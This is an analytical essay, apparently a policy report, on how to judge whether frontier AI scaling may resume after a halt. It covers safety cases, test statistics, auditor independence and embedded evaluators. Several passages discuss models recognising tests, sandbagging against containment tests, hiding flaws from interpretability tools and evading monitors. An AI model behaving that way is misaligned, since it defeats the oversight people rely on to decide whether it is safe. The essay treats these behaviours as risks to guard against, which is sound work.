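An unclaimed reward for finding a lie that the tool missed is evidence that the tool is sound only if people searched for one. If a missed lie takes 400 hours on average to find, the chance of finding none in 2,000 hours of searching is less than 1%. If nobody logged the hours, the judge cannot tell whether the reward went unclaimed because the tool is sound or because nobody tried to win it.

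People who want the halt to continue may also file weak refutations to delay the restart. The rules therefore need to define a valid refutation in advance and set a closing date. A refundable deposit would deter some frivolous claims, although it might also deter students.

### When three tests are really one

Requiring several kinds of evidence is probably the most common advice about safety. Suppose three tests each pass a defective method 10% of the time. If they fail independently, a defective method will pass all three only 0.1% of the time. But suppose that 5% of the time a single flaw defeats all three, perhaps because the model recognises tests in general. The chance of passing all three is then

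$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1^3 \approx 5\%$$

or about fifty times as high. Adding a fourth test, or a tenth, will not bring it below 5%.

This difference can decide the outcome. Suppose a method has a 30% chance of working, and a working method always passes. After three passes, the judge should be 99.8% sure that it works if the tests were independent, but only about 89% sure given the shared flaw, just below a 90% bar. If instead a working method passes each test 90% of the time, it will pass all three only 73% of the time, so a developer can fairly object to tests that add little new information.

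OpenAI relies on layers of protection, and if one fails, the others should prevent harm, limit it or raise an alert (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). If the models that OpenAI uses to attack its own containment deliberately held back, containment would look stronger than it is. The same behavior might also inflate those models' results on alignment tests, so the containment and alignment results would not be independent.

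Different kinds of evidence are less likely to fail together. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes four claims that OpenAI set out in advance when it invited Apollo Research to assess whether its models could secretly work against the company: that training gave no incentive for subversion, that strong tests and attacks do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Training records, test results and logs of everyday use have different weaknesses, so this set is better than four tests of behaviour. But the third claim depends partly on the fourth, because a log that contains no attempts is much weaker evidence if monitors could not detect a model's reasoning about subversion.

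### How many trials without a failure

Independent tests still have to be large enough. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

and this falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. A developer that has seen no failures in *n* trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To claim a rate below one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. If it sees one failure, it needs about 4.7 million. And if it repairs the model after that failure, it is testing a different model and should start counting again.

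The trials must also be representative. A developer could write 3,000 scenarios and run each one 1,000 times, for three million runs in total. If a model nearly always behaves the same way within a scenario, the developer has in effect tested only 3,000 situations, and the rule of three supports a bound of about one in a thousand.

One in a million is also not very demanding. At that rate, a model that carries out 100 million tasks a day would fail 100 times daily, which is tolerable only if the failures are minor. For serious accidents, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative limit of one chance in ten million a year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. To support that limit by trials alone, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Counting failures can therefore support a claim about minor and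 moderately common failures, but a claim about catastrophe has to rest mostly on an argument about why it would not happen.

### Safety cases

Engineers in the nuclear, oil and aviation industries put such arguments in a safety case. According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases emerged after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question a rules-based approach, in which companies only had to follow set design rules. With a safety case, the system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer shows that it is safe enough. The document states an objective, such as the limit on fatal accidents above, an argument that the system meets it, the evidence for each step, and the scope, or the conditions under which the argument holds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these arguments as "structured" and "defensible".

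The scope of a case matters for a restart because a result from one model could otherwise be stretched to cover a much larger one. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example in which the argument allows for one year of improvements from better prompting and supporting software, and for some extra training. Beyond that, the developer must write a new case. This limit works only if someone checks when it has been reached.

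On 28 September 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for applying safety cases to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a reactor.

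Some of OpenAI's guidelines would make a false pass harder. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the head of safety, the chief scientist, and either the head of research or a vice-president would review the case, and each could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds at which this would block progress. They would also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

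By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. This improves on conditions that mentioned only confidence. But Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case must be about outcomes, and most of the September guidelines prescribe steps. A team could review its data, secure its logs, collect every signature and still start a dangerous run. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it. OpenAI would hold senior managers accountable for incidents in their performance reviews, which might make them more careful or slower to call something an incident.

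The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol plane. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct, a danger that had existed in the design for decades. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case in the years before the crash. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people who worked on the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long. They treated the document as paperwork and left roughly 40% of the hazards open. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

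Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised the general objection in 2011 that people assigned to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show how the system could be unsafe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics think safety cases create false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but practitioners are hardly neutral.

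Developers have stronger reasons than BAE Systems did to collect only favourable evidence, but the format can be changed to account for this. The judge could pay a second team to write the strongest case that the system is dangerous, and require the developer to answer each point. The second team could still miss what the developer missed if both rely on the same data. For every claim, the developer could also name in advance a finding that would make it withdraw the claim. OpenAI's guidelines go partway by including dissents and "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a run has gone badly and explain why. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel that must resolve dissent as well as record it, with a representative who can speak for anonymous dissenters.

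### Lifting a halt in steps

Even a better test will sometimes pass a defective method, and the damage then depends on how much training the pass permits. If the limit on training rises in steps, each pass permits only a little more. Smaller steps reduce the damage from each false pass but require more tests, which makes at least one false pass more likely. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in 2025 that OpenAI's framework called for new tests each time effective computing power (adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, Anthropic's each time it rose fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it rose sixfold. Going from 10²⁴ operations to 10²⁷, a thousandfold increase, would take about ten tests at OpenAI's interval, five at Anthropic's and four at Google DeepMind's. With ten tests and a 5% false-pass rate, a developer with a defective method would have about a 40% chance of at least one false pass,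 but each would allow only a doubling.

If a limit on raw computing power triples each year and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective computing power grows ninefold a year. The treaty would have to restrict research on algorithms, as MIRI's draft does, or set its steps in effective computing power, which is harder to measure. Steps also offer little protection if capability jumps between them. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends making teams report a capability well before it reaches the level that would trigger a pause, which leaves some margin for surprises.

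Each permit to scale could expire, perhaps after a year, with the limit automatically returning to the halt level unless the developer had passed the tests again at the new size. Biogen, by contrast, had up to nine years to confirm that aducanumab worked. An expiring permit gives the developer a strong reason to finish the tests, because delay would hurt the developer. However, models already trained would still exist, and a developer that had spent billions on data centres would press hard for renewal. People who wanted the halt to continue could get their way by stalling the tests, so the judge should have to finish her part by a set date or extend the permit for a short, fixed period.

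A fixed time limit avoids arguments about evidence. Anthropic's six-week delay was an example, and the company said it made the decision independently of any security incidents, according to InfoCom. Finke thinks a fixed time limit could serve as a stopgap while experts work out better conditions. He also warns that the expiry date would give everyone with a stake in renewal a deadline to lobby towards.

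Finke recommends a five-year term during which a new organisation writes the conditions for relaxing the limits. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. He prefers that all the parties agree on the conditions, since an organisation deciding alone might be too lax for some governments and too strict for others. If unanimity seemed too unlikely, the agreement of a named subset of the parties could be enough. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest large data centre so far took about that long to build, so the others would have time to respond to a newcomer.

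The five years are the plan's main strength because they would let the organisation see how safety research fared under the limits before deciding what to demand. They are also a weakness, because results would arrive while the organisation was still writing its conditions. By the fourth year, developers would know which methods looked promising and could legally lobby for conditions that those methods would meet.

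A modified version would settle the procedure at the start and leave only the technical content until later. The founding treaty could fix the tolerable false-pass rate, the rule for amendments and the random choice of tests before anyone knew whom those rules would favour. Finke lets parties that fail to agree either extend the agreement by two years or end it. If the treaty instead raised the limit by one small step and then held it there, neither side could get everything it wanted by refusing to negotiate.

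### One milestone, rewritten

The familiar, weak version is "Scaling may resume when interpretability tools find every planted flaw in a test model." It does not specify the model's size, who plants the flaws, how many there are, how often a developer may try, or what happens next. A stronger version might read as follows.

> Each developer registers one version of its tool and gives it to the judge. An outside team then trains 40 models, the largest at the current limit on training. It plants ten flaws in each of 30 models, drawn at random from a list the developer has not seen, and leaves the other ten models clean. At least 100 of the flaws must come from rewarding bad behaviour during otherwise ordinary training. The tool passes if it finds all 300 flaws and raises a false alarm on no more than one clean model. A developer may try twice a year, with new flaws each time, and the judge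 publishes every result. For six months after a pass, a public fund pays $1 million to each person who independently shows a dangerous flaw that the tool misses, and a confirmed miss cancels the pass. If no miss is confirmed in that time, and a separate team finds that the developer can contain the next model, the developer may train models up to three times as large for one year. The limit then returns to its earlier level unless the tool has passed again at the new size. Changes to these rules apply only to attempts registered afterwards.

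On these illustrative figures, a tool that misses one flaw in a hundred would pass the weak version with twenty flaws 82% of the time. It would pass the strong version about 5% of the time, or about 10% if it used both attempts in a year. A tool that misses only one in a thousand would pass the strong version 74% of the time on its first attempt and 93% within two, so it would rarely be delayed for more than a year. Training the test models would be expensive, and developers could pay for it.

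By the rule of three, finding all 300 flaws shows that the tool probably misses fewer than 1% of flaws of the kinds on the list. The test doesn't measure how often the tool misses other kinds. If 5% of the dangerous flaws in real models were of kinds the outside team hadn't imagined, and the tool caught only half of those, it would miss at least 2.5% of all dangerous flaws. The reward might uncover some of the missed flaws, but only those that a person could find within six months.

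The next model would also be three times as large as anything in the test. If it had learned to hide its flaws from this sort of tool, the first sign of this might appear during a training run that the criterion had permitted. Containment would then be the only defence, and the team that approved the containment would have tested it against weaker models.

A government could still abandon the procedure in an emergency. Even if none did, several clauses would depend on the honesty and skill of one person, the judge, who appoints the outside team, decides whether a missed flaw is dangerous enough to count, and confirms or dismisses each claimed refutation. A judge who wanted scaling to resume could dismiss every claimed refutation without breaking a written rule.

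## Choosing and paying the judge

Even if a treaty words its criterion carefully, someone has to decide whether a particular flaw is dangerous enough to count. A developer that chooses, pays or can replace that person may not need to game the criterion. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from India, where researchers changed who hired pollution auditors and then measured how much the factories polluted.

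### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of the state's more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution regulator, which can fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors would report more honestly if the plants no longer hired them.

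The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities. For two years, a random half had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to take the measurements and make a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy, so the most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

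The other half kept the old system, in which plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost up to 40,000 to do properly. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements. The engineers checked these plants too and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. In a summary of the research, Duflo and colleagues report that auditors put 7% of plants over the limit for particulates (airborne dust and soot) when the true share was 59%. Auditors placed nearly three-quarters of plants in a narrow range just under the limit, where only 19% belonged.

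The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less common. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully on the plants that had not hired them, so better auditors do not explain the change. The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, a 28% fall according to the summary. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

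Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most. They argue that each would be weak alone. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. The old rules already allowed the regulator to disqualify dishonest auditors and stopped an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet false reports were routine.

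The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy for AI. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can measure whether a model that does not exist yet will be dangerous. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes what a monitor should notice and checks whether the monitor reports it. A treaty body could do this by adding a model with a known flaw, or a doctored log, to the evidence an auditor receives. If each audit had a 20% chance of containing a trap, an auditor who approved everything would have an 89% chance of being exposed within ten audits. The traps would test the auditor's honesty and diligence, but only on flaws that somebody knows how to plant.

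### Ratings that the seller pays for

Credit rating agencies work much as Gujarat's auditors did before the reform. A company or bank that sells bonds pays an agency to grade how likely investors are to be repaid. The seller can approach several agencies and publish only the ratings it likes, which economists call ratings shopping.

In 2009 Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled how bond ratings can be inflated even when every agency is honest, because the issuer chooses which rating to publish. Suppose three agencies each estimate a bond's quality with independent errors that have a standard deviation of one grade. If the issuer publishes only the highest estimate, it will be about 0.85 grades too high on average. Issuers gain more from shopping for ratings when a bond is complicated, because the agencies disagree more. Judging the safety of a new kind of AI model is similar to rating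 a complicated bond. In a 2012 model by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, competition between agencies can make investors worse off, because each extra agency gives the issuer another chance of a flattering rating. A growing market in AI auditors would therefore not be reassuring by itself if developers chose their own auditors.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities that few investors could assess themselves. According to the official US inquiry into the crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. That figure does not show how much issuers' payments to the agency affected its ratings, because house prices also fell across the whole country, which hardly anyone had planned for. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies that come closer to showing this. Griffin and Tang found that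 one agency's internal surveillance team judged bundled debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

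In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign credit rating agencies to bond issuers, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to plants. Congress replaced the proposal with a study, and issuers still choose their own rating agencies.

### Who could judge an AI restart

Several candidates could judge whether AI research milestones have been met, and some of them already review developers' work. This table describes the usual arrangements, most of which a treaty could change.

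| Judge | Who appoints and pays it | What it can see | Can it refuse a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | The company or its parent nonprofit | Anything it asks for, in principle | Yes, if its members are willing |
| Embedded outside evaluators | The developer selects them, and some take no payment | What the developer agrees to show | No |
| Government institute | Ministers, with public money | What developers volunteer | Not at present in Britain or the United States |
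| Private auditor required by law | Usually the developer | What the law or contract covers | Only if the law says so |
| International expert council | The states in the treaty | What the treaty guarantees | Only if the treaty says so |
| Anyone, through open research | Nobody | Nearly all training methods, but not the models' parameters | No |

The judge with the clearest power to refuse is the one closest to the developer, its own board. In 2024 OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a model's release. That power covers releases, but a resumption criterion would govern training, which comes earlier. A board can also lose its power by using it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of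 the directors who had removed him left the board. The dispute was not openly about safety, but any director considering blocking a restart will remember it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The argument for this access is that tests on a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Resuming scaling is also a decision about training, so a judge who saw only finished models would have little relevant evidence.

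Anthropic moved first. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators start with fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and says they should hold no shares in the company they assess, but Anthropic still chooses them.

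OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information but, under Apollo's terms as quoted by thezvi, "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

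Transluce published its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Starting in December, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests and will take no payment. OpenAI approves each reviewer and decides on every request for further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, a simple safeguard that any treaty could copy. It will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those would include a model waiting for permission to resume training, so the public would not see Transluce's results for the most important case.

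The main complaint is that this falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and it expects the relationships to deepen. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR will examine less than it had proposed.

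The short contracts worry me more than the missing messages. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, but it has not yet agreed terms with OpenAI. An assessor in that position takes no money but can still lose access it badly wants by being difficult, much as an auditor in Gujarat could lose next year's contract. Goodfire is even more like a supplier. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work, and thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

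None of these evaluators can stop a restart. They can tell the public or the board that it looks unsafe, but the developer decides whether to go ahead.

### Governments, hired auditors and councils

Government institutes do not depend on a developer's money. The British and American ones test models before release, but only because developers let them, and neither can block a release or a training run. A legislature could give an institute that power, as Japan did with its nuclear regulator. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on one developer's policy proposals, argues that with roughly five frontier companies to cover, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from nothing. However, an institute answers to ministers, who may want scaling to resume and can set its advice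 aside, as British ministers did with their geologists' advice on fracking.

State law could instead require developers to hire private auditors. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required large developers to retain an outside auditor every year. The developer would have picked and paid the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before 2009. On auditing, California's 2025 law requires only that developers describe in their published safety frameworks how they use outside assessors. The state could make an audit requirement much stronger at little cost by choosing the auditor at random and collecting the fee itself.

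An international treaty would need a judge that rival governments trust. Finke considers an expert council, appointed by the parties, that would have to approve any relaxation of the limits. As a first step, he proposes surveying experts in the United States and China about the risks and the most promising remedies. He expects many contradictory answers and no clear majority, which suggests that a council would also start out divided. The nearest existing body is the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, whose forty members serve in a personal capacity. Its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, so it has no power to refuse approval.

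A council's independence would depend on the details of how its members are appointed and removed. If a government can recall a member, that member is the government's delegate. A long, non-renewable term that could be cut short only for proven misconduct would remove most of a member's reason to please whoever appointed them. Even then, governments might ignore the council, as the International Whaling Commission ignored its scientists' unanimous advice.

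### Letting everyone look

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would rely much less on a chosen judge. Under its "total research transparency", developers would publish their training code and algorithms, and outside researchers could run experiments on the same systems. Only the models' parameters, customer data and a little other sensitive material would stay secret. An evaluator with a fixed scope has to request particular documents and tends to find what she already suspected. With open research, someone could notice a problem nobody had thought to ask about and discuss it with colleagues the same day.

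Openness also helps anyone who wants to build a dangerous model in secret. A member of the project has made rough estimates of this trade-off, based on personal judgement. Full transparency would give the outside world about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, but would leak 38% of progress in capabilities to secret projects. If a closed group of auditors saw everything and released only redacted reports, the figures would be 40% and 24%. If the auditors released only an occasional yes or no, the figures would be zero and 7%. By these estimates, the middle option, which resembles today's embedded evaluations, loses more than half of the useful information and prevents about a third of the leaks, compared with full transparency.

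Companies would resist publishing their most valuable secrets, and no frontier developer has come close to doing so. Publication also doesn't ensure that anyone checks the work. The journals in the COMPare study could have compared papers with public trial registers, but hardly anyone did. Competing developers would have the skill to find faults, but little reason to report them if one result ended the halt for everyone. Someone would still have to pay people to read the code, and someone would have to decide whether the milestone had been met.

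### Dissent

People inside a developer are often the first to know that a test was rigged. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes their account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals reduced what evaluators could learn, whatever OpenAI's reason for them.

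The rules for Apollo's team make this worse. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer could hardly use that channel to report her manager in confidence. Japan's nuclear regulator, by contrast, kept the Hamaoka tip secret.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* covers AI safety as well as misconduct, and has sections on retaliation and on reporting outside the company. Such a policy is worth having, but the company that wrote it also enforces it. California's 2025 law goes further. It protects employees who work on serious risks when they report dangers to the state, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

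Protecting a whistleblower from dismissal does not replace the wealth she may lose by reporting. Suppose an engineer's shares would gain $5 million if scaling resumed. If investigators confirmed her report and the halt continued, she would lose that gain, so she would need a reward of at least $5 million to break even. The US securities regulator already pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the larger penalties it collects, and at 10%, a $50 million penalty would cover her reward.

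Judges can disagree with each other, and a verdict alone hides the disagreement. Suppose a council of ten has to be 90% sure that scaling is safe. Eight members are 98% sure and two are 40% sure. A majority vote would approve the method, although the average confidence is 86%, below the bar. If the two dissenters have seen something that the others missed, even 86% is too high. Publishing each member's estimate and reasons would show governments this disagreement, and whether a dissenter actually objects to building superintelligence at all. METR did something similar when it reported that its researchers were divided over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold for automated research.

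### Penalties for a false pass

A judge or developer that expects to pay for a false pass has a reason to avoid one. The usual objection is that penalties after a catastrophe deter nobody, because there may be no court left to impose them. Even a survivable disaster can do more damage than a company can pay for. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage and the developer was worth $1 trillion, it could pay for at most a tenth of the harm, and would have reason to take only a tenth of the care.

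This objection is right about penalties imposed only after a catastrophe. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed penalizing smaller accidents instead, with punitive damages that reflect how much worse they might have been. If there were a thousand minor escapes for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a penalty of $10 billion per escape would give the developer roughly the right incentive. Nobody knows the true ratio. Such a penalty would also give developers a strong reason to conceal escapes, so it would work only if whistleblowers were protected.

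Governments have begun to act on incidents short of catastrophe. In November California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested the claim yet. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, is what would give a developer's other obligations consequences. It notes that the proposals it reviewed reduce liability to a single principle and leave the workable standard for later.

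The Gujarat experiment suggests that a small penalty people expect to face can deter them more than a large one they don't expect. Under the old rules, a dishonest auditor could lose the right to work, but the regulator seldom checked. Under the new rules, the least accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees (roughly $350) less per audit than the most accurate, and repeat measurements were likely to expose inaccuracy. Evidence from outside the random assignment indicates that this pay rule improved reporting beyond the effect of the other changes.

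Judges of an AI milestone could face the same kind of rule. Punishing them only for false passes would teach them to refuse everything. They could instead earn part of their fee on cases whose answers the treaty body already knew, some with a planted defect and some without, and lose money for passing a defective case or refusing a sound one.

### Too few people

All of these designs need enough competent judges to choose from. AI companies now rely on a handful of small outside evaluators, mostly nonprofits, and one of them, METR, works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. When METR helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, it supplied two members of a three-person team that had six days on site. Mother Jones reports that the team had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material. The team considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.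 A judge who used developers' models to examine developers' evidence would also depend on the developers for analysis.

Choosing judges at random works only if the pool is sound. Suppose 60% of qualified experts have recently worked for a developer, hope to work for one, or own shares in one. A randomly drawn panel of nine would then have a majority of such people about 73% of the time. If the figure were 30% instead of 60%, they would be a majority about 10% of the time. Excluding everyone with a connection would nominally solve this, but the panel would then have no inside experience of frontier models.

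Waiting periods are a compromise. A rule could bar a judge from working for any developer for two years after a decision and require that she be paid during that time. She would still have her knowledge of earlier models, but no prospect of an immediate reward from a developer. OpenAI's protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include one on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

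Training more people takes longer but addresses the cause. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model and that the problem, as always, is money. Two hundred assessors at $600,000 a year each would cost $120 million, a little over 1% of the $10 billion that an earlier restart might be worth to one developer. A central fund financed by a levy on all developers could pay them, as the pool did in Gujarat, provided that no developer could withhold its share from an assessor it disliked. Recruiting two hundred people who understand frontier models and do not want to build them would probably take several years, so a government that expects to need assessors would have to start hiring before the halt begins.
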